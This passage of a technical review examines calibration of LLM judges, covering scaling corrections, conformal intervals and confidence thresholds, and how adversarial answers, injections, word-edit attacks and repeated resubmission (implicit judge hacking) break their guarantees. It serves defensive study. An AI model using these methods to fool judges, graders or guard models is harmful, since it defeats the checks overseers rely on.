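Michael and colleagues found a milder problem in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, most of which answered questions themselves. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

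To isolate difficulty, the team had models guess the age at which a person would die and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the average stated probability was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the average stated probability was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The reasoning models adjusted to the difficulty much better, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

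In one of their tests, which resembled judging, models read supplied answers, about half of them fabricated, and stated how likely each was to be correct. The probabilities tended to be too high, which fits the leniency that Cai and colleagues found in judges of image questions. The hard-easy effect means that a judge's confidence is least reliable on the candidates where the judge makes the most mistakes.

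### A model that reads the other judges' reasons

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose another model, called a fuser. It receives the question, the two answers, and every judge's verdict, confidence and explanation, then gives its own verdict and confidence. The table compares three fusers with simpler ways of combining the judges.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 10.8 |
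| Vote weighted by confidence | 80.0% | 10.4 |
| Vote that gives uncertain judges less weight (entropy weighting) | 81.7% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as fuser | 68.6% | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o as fuser | 49.7% | 44.1 |

With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, the model that combines the judges' verdicts, accuracy was 8.9 points higher than when the same model judged alone, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by almost half. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority 46 times and was right 34 times, while GPT-4o overruled it 118 times and was right only 6 times. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best judges on its own but did worse as a fuser, so skill at judging doesn't guarantee skill at combining verdicts.

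Qwen3-235B was the best of 12 fusers the team compared on 350 pairs, so its advantage would probably shrink on new data. The weighted votes came fairly close without another model call. They also avoid having a model read other judges' explanations, a step attackers can exploit with forged opinions.

### Correcting confidence with one number

An operator with some labelled verdicts can correct a single judge's confidence. The simplest common method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each confidence by a number T:

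corrected confidence = σ(logit(s) / T), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the original confidence, and σ turns the result back into a probability. (This "logit" is calculated from the confidence and is different from the model's raw scores above.) A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%. The operator picks the T that best fits the labelled verdicts, usually by minimising log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

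For the judge in the example, the best T is about 2.5. It turns 95% into 76% and 70% into 58%, and the ECE falls from 0.14 to about 0.035. The 58% is now too low, because 65% of those verdicts were right, and a single number can't correct both groups exactly. Platt scaling adds a second number:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

With two numbers, the correction could match both groups in this example exactly. But b raises or lowers every confidence to fit how often the judge was right in the labelled data, and that rate may differ on another task.

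With temperature scaling, the teacher can judge more accurately how far to trust a group of verdicts. But the scaling never changes how the verdicts rank by confidence, so AUROC stays at 0.56.

### Moving a correction to another task

In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. They used eight tasks, including school mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions, with 40 answers each. The judges saw a reference answer and gave each answer a score from 0 to 1. For every pair of tasks, the team fitted a correction on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 from the other. The table shows results for eight small open judges. The last column gives the share of cases where the correction worsened the Brier score.

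| Correction fitted on | ECE | Average change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.393 | None | None |
| One other task, Platt scaling | 0.371 | −0.052 | 34% |
| One other task, temperature scaling | 0.281 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Seven other tasks, temperature scaling | 0.271 | −0.163 | 17% |
| 16 answers from the new task, temperature scaling | 0.254 | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling transferred better than Platt scaling, but a correction fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task worked better than any transferred from other tasks. The best correction still left an ECE of about 0.25. It lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, hardly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by stating 50% every time. Much of the improvement probably came from pulling extreme scores towards the middle, and AUROC stayed at 0.61.

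The prompt may explain part of the high initial error. The judge rates how correct the answer is, from "completely wrong" to "fully correct", but the analysis treats that rating as the probability that the answer is correct. A judge could reasonably give 0.5 to a half-right answer that is wrong according to the answer key.

Corrections borrowed from another task did more harm to better judges. Four newer open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, started with a Brier score of 0.299, and borrowed Platt scaling made it worse in 55% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in the study, started at 0.232. Borrowed Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.052, while fitting on 16 answers from the new task improved it by the same amount. The Claude result is only suggestive because it comes from one judge and 40 answers per task, but a bad correction can do more harm when a judge's confidence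 is already fairly accurate.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a judge can be perfectly calibrated on one task and badly miscalibrated on another with the same share of correct answers, so an operator can't rely on comparing those shares to predict miscalibration. Suppose half the answers are correct on each task, and on each the judge scores half the answers at 75% and the other half at 25%. On one task, 75% of the high-scoring answers and 25% of the low-scoring ones are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. On the other, the proportions are reversed, and every score is wrong by 50 points. In the experiments, the difference in the share of correct answers between tasks was only weakly related to how badly Platt scaling transferred. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers.

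The judge's error on a few labelled answers from the new task was a better warning. An operator who has those labels might as well use them to fit the correction directly.

Recalibration can also disrupt a system that relies on a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5, a Platt correction fitted on the other seven tasks cut the share they accepted from 74% to 37% and made the decisions worse overall. Anyone who corrects a judge's confidence has to choose the threshold again.

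### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The methods so far suit verdicts that are either right or wrong. For a judge that gives marks, conformal prediction provides an interval around each mark that should contain the human mark at a chosen rate. One version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps. Suppose the history teacher uses a judge to mark essays out of 10.

1. The teacher marks nine essays, and the judge marks the same nine.
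2. For each essay, the software calculates the difference between the two marks, ignoring its direction. In order, the differences are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4.
3. The teacher wants intervals that are right 80% of the time. The software multiplies 0.8 by the number of essays plus one, which gives 8, and takes the eighth smallest difference, which is 2.
4. The judge gives a new essay a 6. The interval is 6 plus or minus 2, or 4 to 8.

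With n marked essays and an accepted miss rate of α, the software takes the difference at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

This works because the new essay also has a difference, though it is still unknown. If the essay comes from the same source as the other nine, its difference is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, and the interval contains the teacher's mark in eight of them. The technical condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new essays would not change their statistical pattern. A candidate written to fool the judge breaks this condition.

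The guarantee holds even for a bad judge. A judge that gave random marks would also get 80% coverage, but with very wide intervals, so the width shows how useful the judge is. Higher coverage also requires wider intervals. For 90%, the teacher would need the ninth difference, which is 4, and the interval would run from 2 to 10. For 95%, the teacher would need a tenth difference, but there are only nine, so the interval would have to cover the whole scale.

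The promised rate is also an average over all essays, so intervals could meet it while being right less often for bad essays and more often for good ones.

### Interval widths for text judges

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine conformal methods on judges that rate text from 1 to 5. The simple version above gives every candidate an interval of the same width. Most of the nine adjust the width using the logits for each possible rating, so a judge that splits its probability between 2 and 4 can get a wider interval than one that puts most of it on 3. The team used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, with a target of 90%, and averaged results over 30 random splits.

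The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini (July 2024) with R2CCP, the method the team thought best balanced width and coverage. An interval covering the whole scale has a width of 4.

| What the judge rated | Width | Coverage | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Summaries, relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 93.4% |
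| Summaries, coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| Reasoning, GSM8K | 2.15 | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| Reasoning, CosmosQA | 2.96 | 85.9% | 89.5% |

Rounding moves the ends of each interval to ratings that people could have given. If ratings must be whole numbers, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only 3. Widening it to run from 2 to 4 adds the ratings 2 and 4 and increases the width by only 0.3.

Coverage was close to the target for summaries but fell short on the reasoning datasets. Sheng and colleagues suggest that these datasets were too small, at about 200 examples each, and found that coverage improved as they used more of the calibration data. In theory, though, the guarantee holds on average for a calibration set of any size, and random splits satisfy its exchangeability condition, so the shortfall may come from approximations in the more elaborate methods.

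The team also used the midpoint of the interval as a corrected score. On fluency, this cut GPT-4o mini's average error from 1.98 points to 0.49. Judging by the paper's figures, nearly all the original errors were about two points, so adding a constant might have reduced the error almost as much. The correction raised the rank correlation with human scores only from 0.22 to 0.33, so the judge was still poor at telling which summaries were more fluent.

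### Wider intervals for judges of images

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, April 2026) applied the same methods to judges that see images. One person had rated each of the 5,717 answers, from 14 kinds of task, on a scale of 1 to 5. To contain the human rating 90% of the time, LLaVA-Critic-7B's intervals had to average 3.05 points wide, out of a possible 4. The average was 3.13 for the 15-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

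A score of 3 might come with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5, which rules out very little. Rounding LLaVA-Critic's intervals to whole ratings raised coverage to 98%, but 68.8% of the intervals spanned more than three-quarters of the scale.

Interval width depended heavily on the task. For LLaVA-Critic, it ranged from 2.08 points for questions about how attractive an image is to 3.50 for questions about infographics. With the same judge and method, the intervals for a separate set of image captions were only 0.68 points wide. Several people had rated each caption, and their average is steadier than one person's rating. Even a perfect judge would need wide intervals if the human ratings were erratic. The captions were also easier for this judge to assess, so the comparison doesn't show how much narrower the intervals were because of better ratings.

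Kumar and colleagues warn that a judge may rank answers well without scoring them precisely. LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated most strongly with human ratings on questions about charts (0.51), but the intervals meant to contain the human rating were 3.08 points wide. On questions based on Wikipedia images, the correlation was only 0.16 and the intervals were 2.38 points wide. Narrow intervals can also be misleading, because if people give nearly every answer a 4, an interval around 4 will usually contain the human rating even if the judge's score doesn't depend on the answer.

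Gemini 2.5 Flash had the narrowest intervals even though its token probabilities were badly calibrated. It gave more than 99% probability to a single rating in 83% of cases, but matched the human rating only 32% of the time. The conformal method still learned from the small probabilities left for the other ratings, which showed, for instance, whether the second choice was close to the first. Adding the other two judges' probabilities to Gemini's widened the intervals to 3.14 points.

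Using a single calibration set for all 14 tasks makes the intervals for easy tasks wider than necessary. When the team calibrated easy, medium and hard tasks separately, the rounded intervals for easy tasks shrank from 3.55 to 2.96 points, and coverage on hard tasks rose from 96.7% to 98.2%.

### Weighting the judgements of newer models

The ECE figures above come mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, tested three more recent judges in October 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3. They measured whether confidence helps a judge choose the better of two answers, which is a different question from calibration.

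Their judges check each answer against a list of criteria and return a yes or no for each. Most systems count every criterion equally, so one doubtful verdict about tone can decide a close comparison. Pan and colleagues put each question to the judge in six wordings with the same meaning. If five of the six replies are "yes", the score is 0.83, which is 0.17 away from a full "yes". The software compares that distance with the errors on about 2,000 labelled judgements:

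weight = (1 + number of labelled judgements with an error at least as large) / (number of labelled judgements + 1)

Pan and colleagues report that giving a low weight to verdicts that change with the wording consistently improved accuracy. A related method weights each criterion by agreement across repeated random runs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.1% on one benchmark, hardly changed on another (78.0% to 78.1%), and fell from 72.9% to 71.1% on a third.

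The proof shows that the method will rarely give a correct verdict a very low weight, but it doesn't guarantee that a wrong verdict will get a very low weight. If a judge makes the same mistake in all six wordings, that mistake gets full weight. The proof also requires the labelled judgements to be exchangeable with the new ones. Pan and colleagues took their labelled judgements from a separate collection and rely on its variety of subjects to meet this condition, but Afrin and Shihab's results are a reason to check that the condition holds on each new task.

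## Using confidence when inputs are adversarial

The history teacher planned to accept the judge's most confident verdicts and mark the other answers by hand. Researchers call this selective judging. The teacher has to choose a confidence threshold, and lowering it leaves fewer answers to mark but lets through more errors.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Their judges compare two texts, and a verdict is correct if it matches the human preference. The user sets α, the share of accepted verdicts that may be wrong, and δ, the risk that the method picks too low a threshold because of an unlucky calibration sample. The guarantee for a threshold λ is:

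P(verdict matches people's choice | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

The method has four steps.

1. People label a calibration set, which had 500 comparisons in the two main tests.
2. The software starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the verdicts above it and the errors among them.
3. It finds the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ. For 30 errors in 600 verdicts and a δ of 0.1, this is about 6.3%, compared with an observed rate of 5%.
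4. It lowers the threshold in small steps and stops at the last one where this upper limit is no higher than α.

The table shows results on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The target was 85% agreement, and the team repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Comparisons accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no threshold | 100% | 0% |
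| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold of 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, lowest threshold with under 15% errors in calibration | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows what happens if the user assumes that 85% confidence means 85% accuracy. The third row leaves out the safety margin from step 3 and misses the target almost half the time.

In the cascade, a cheap judge (Mistral-7B) goes first and passes doubtful comparisons to GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo then passes its own doubtful ones to GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge has its own confidence threshold. GPT-4 Turbo gave only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts.

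The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a better measure lets the user accept more verdicts. Jung and colleagues ran each judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human choices in the prompt, and averaged the probabilities. On another dataset, AlpacaEval, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels still lowered it to 0.113, so most of the gain did not come from imitating people's preferences.

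### How an attack breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, though none of the answers were meant to fool the judge. The method still met its target in over 90% of runs, but with a target of 85% agreement, the share of comparisons it accepted fell from 63.2% to 55.4%.

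Suppose 600 verdicts on honest answers clear the teacher's threshold and 30 of them are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Then 80 students submit wrong answers with an attack that makes the judge confidently mark them correct. All 80 verdicts clear the threshold, so 110 of the 680 accepted verdicts are now wrong, or 16%. The error rate estimated from the calibration data is still 5%. Just 34 such answers would push the actual rate above 10%.

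Raising the threshold could make this worse. Suppose 400 verdicts on honest answers pass a stricter threshold, 12 of them wrong, and the 80 wrong verdicts on attacked answers still pass too. The error rate is then 92 out of 480, or 19%, because the stricter threshold has removed only verdicts on honest answers.

The teacher might not notice the attack from the workload either. If the 600 verdicts came from 1,000 honest answers, adding the 80 attacked ones raises the share that clears the threshold from 60% to 63%, which could be chance. Checking a random sample of accepted verdicts by hand is more informative. In a sample of 50, the teacher would expect two or three errors normally and about eight during the attack. An alarm that goes off at six or more errors would do so about 84% of the time during the attack and 4% of the time otherwise.

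Conformal intervals fail in the same way. Suppose they contain the teacher's mark for 90% of honest essays but for none of the attacked ones. If one essay in ten is attacked, overall coverage falls to 81%.

### When a new threshold can repair the damage

Whether a new threshold helps depends on who uses the attack. This is an inference from signal detection theory, not an experimental result. Suppose a judge gives each answer an internal score for how well supported it seems, and accepts answers that score above a threshold. Right answers score two standard deviations higher than wrong ones on average (d' = 2), and the threshold is halfway between the two averages. An attack then raises an answer's score by one standard deviation.

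| Who uses the attack | Threshold | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Original | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Everybody | Original | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Everybody | One unit higher | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Only authors of wrong answers | Original | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| Only authors of wrong answers | Half a unit higher | 69% | 31% | 1 |
| Only authors of wrong answers | One unit higher | 84% | 50% | 1 |

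If every answer contains the attack, raising the threshold by one unit restores the original rates of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If only wrong answers contain it, they are harder to tell from right ones, and no single threshold restores both rates. Rejecting 84% of wrong answers again would mean rejecting half of the right ones.

In the JUPE experiment on image questions, as in the first case, right and wrong answers both came with explanations, and the judges' threshold fell while d' barely changed. If only the wrong answers had come with plain justifications, as in the second case, d' would have fallen from 0.54 to about 0.20, by a rough estimate that combines the experiment's average rates.

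A teacher who requires an explanation with every answer could therefore choose the threshold using explained answers, which would cancel out much of the shift. Some damage would remain if the explanations helped wrong answers more than right ones, or helped some wrong answers much more than others.

Temperature scaling can't help either, because it doesn't change how answers are ranked. If a wrong answer containing an attack outranks an honest right one, it will still do so after scaling. To separate them, the teacher needs other information, such as the output of an attack detector.

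### Corrections for data that have changed

It is impossible to determine from unlabelled answers alone how far confidence has shifted. A proof by Afrin and Shihab considers a correction method that receives new answers it can't distinguish from one another. In one case 25% of them are correct, and in the other 75% are. The method must give the same confidence in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one. An operator who suspects an attack therefore needs labels for some of the suspicious answers.

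Importance weighting, a common correction for changed data, gives more weight to calibration items that resemble the new ones. The correction is exact if similar items are equally likely to be correct in both sets and every kind of new item also appears in the calibration set. In an artificial test designed to meet these conditions, weighting improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

When Afrin and Shihab moved judges between real tasks, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. Texts from different tasks had so little in common that a simple classifier could usually tell them apart perfectly. A new kind of attack poses the same problem, because the calibration set contains no similar examples to weight more heavily.

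They also devised a test that can prove a correction has failed on new data. It never reported a failure when the correction had worked, but it needed an impractical number of labels. In simulations it detected no failures with up to 256 labelled answers from the new task, and only 12.8% of failures with 1,024. The teacher's check of 50 verdicts needs far fewer labels because it only has to give reason to suspect a failure.

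### Tests with hostile text

There is little direct evidence on how attacks affect judges' confidence. Jung and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues, and Afrin and Shihab all measured confidence on ordinary answers. The closest tests involve models doing related tasks.

Guard models screen text for harmful content. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that they were overconfident and that their calibration got worse on jailbreak attacks and on replies from other models, according to a summary in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Jailbreaks usually target the chatbot, so text written to mislead the guard model might hurt its calibration more.

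Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks that directly target a model's stated confidence. Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions on medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning, and gave their confidence as a percentage. The researchers then searched for small changes to each question that would lower that percentage. One version of the attack replaced words with synonyms, and another randomly substituted, swapped or removed words. The table gives averages over two models, three datasets and four ways of asking for confidence.

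| | Synonyms | Random word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where confidence fell | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Average fall over all questions | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Right answers that changed | 22.2% | 42.0% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 34.9% | 74.0% |

Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, because removing a word can change what a question means.

Answers often changed without much change in confidence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions on common misconceptions directly, the random edits changed 21.6% of its right answers, but its average confidence fell only from 94.1% to 93.4%. A confidence threshold would have caught few of these changes.

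Repeated sampling didn't help. On the same dataset, random edits lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence on 22% of questions when it reasoned once, and on 67% when the software averaged several reasoned replies. Part of this difference may be noise, because the average varies between runs and the search looks for low values. Obadinma and Zhu also report that most of the defences they tried didn't work or made things worse.

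Another of their attacks adds a string of words to the system prompt, which a student can't edit. Students also usually want the judge to be more confident that their answers are right. Lowering its confidence could still help them, because doubtful verdicts go to a person, who may be more lenient. If enough students did this, the teacher might lower the confidence threshold for human review to reduce the marking.

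An injection that changes a judge's verdict may also raise its confidence, without a separate attack. The injection works by making the desired verdict more probable, so if the software calculates confidence from token probabilities, confidence in that verdict rises too. If the judge states its confidence as a percentage, the attacker can request a high one in the same injected text. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues measured how injections change verdicts and scores, not confidence.

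### Conformal methods described as robust

In *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026), "robust" refers to intervals that depend less on the choice of judge model, not to resistance to attacks. Three judges each produce an interval for a rating, and the method averages the endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have usually agreed with the others. It then widens or narrows the result using a separate calibration set. The proof assumes that all the data come from the same source, and the experiments include no attacked texts.

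The results also raise doubts about the method on clean data. The second calibration should bring average coverage to at least 90%, but coverage was 74.0% on a reading dataset with one way of building the intervals. That is close to the plain average of the three judges' separate figures (72.7%, 73.1% and 76.5%), as it is in most of the table. The single-judge figures also match those of Sheng and colleagues to the last digit, even though Liu describes a different data split. The paper is therefore weak evidence that combining judges makes their intervals more reliable.

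Some conformal methods are designed for hostile inputs. Liu describes one, published by Gendler and colleagues in 2022, that combines conformal prediction with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the results. The method enlarges its prediction sets in proportion to how far an attacker may change the input, and the sets often become too large to be useful.

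A limit on the size of an attacker's change makes sense for an image, where the attacker adjusts some pixels, but a student can add a whole paragraph. Intervals for LLM judges are often wide already, so if they were widened much further, they would cover most of the scale.

Tests of coverage under attack also need a baseline without the attack, because coverage can fall short even then. One of the nine methods that Sheng and colleagues tested covered only 68.9% of the human ratings on one dataset, below the 90% target, with no attack on the judge.

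### Disagreement as a warning

Low confidence can still be a useful warning. In the Chatbot Arena test, an average of 90.2% of people agreed with the majority preference on comparisons the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% on those it declined. The cascade was therefore less confident on comparisons that people also found harder, at least when the answers weren't written to fool the judge.

Disagreement between judges can expose an attack that works on only some of them. Suppose the teacher uses three judges and accepts only unanimous verdicts. If an attack succeeds against each judge 30% of the time, independently, it succeeds against all three 2.7% of the time. But the teacher has more marking to do, because if each judge is independently wrong about 10% of honest answers, the judges will disagree on 27% of them.

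The warning fails when an attack works on nearly every judge. An attack that fools each judge 90% of the time gets a unanimous verdict 73% of the time. RobustJudge's combined attack ranked first against every judge. Li and colleagues don't report how often it fooled all of them on the same item, the figure an operator would need. Plausible explanations could also produce unanimous mistakes, since they misled most of the JUPE judges.

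Repeated runs of one judge give even less warning. Qwen2.5-72B accepted nearly empty answers to school mathematics problems 87.6% of the time. If it judged each answer five times independently, it would accept at least half of the answers all five times, and the software would report 100% confidence in those verdicts.

Attackers can also find confident mistakes by trial and error. Best-of-N, a jailbreak method that makes many attempts, does this unintentionally when some attempts produce replies that the judge wrongly flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this implicit judge hacking. Similarly, a student who can resubmit an answer and learns each time whether it went to the teacher can keep trying until a wrong grade passes a confidence threshold.

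A cascade has another weakness because a confident verdict from the first judge ends the process. On Chatbot Arena, the two cheaper models gave 82.5% of the accepted verdicts, and those comparisons never reached GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker only has to get a confident wrong verdict from the cheapest judge, and small open models have often been easier to fool than large commercial ones. Rechecking a random share of the first judge's confident verdicts with the strongest judge would expose some of the attacks that don't fool both.
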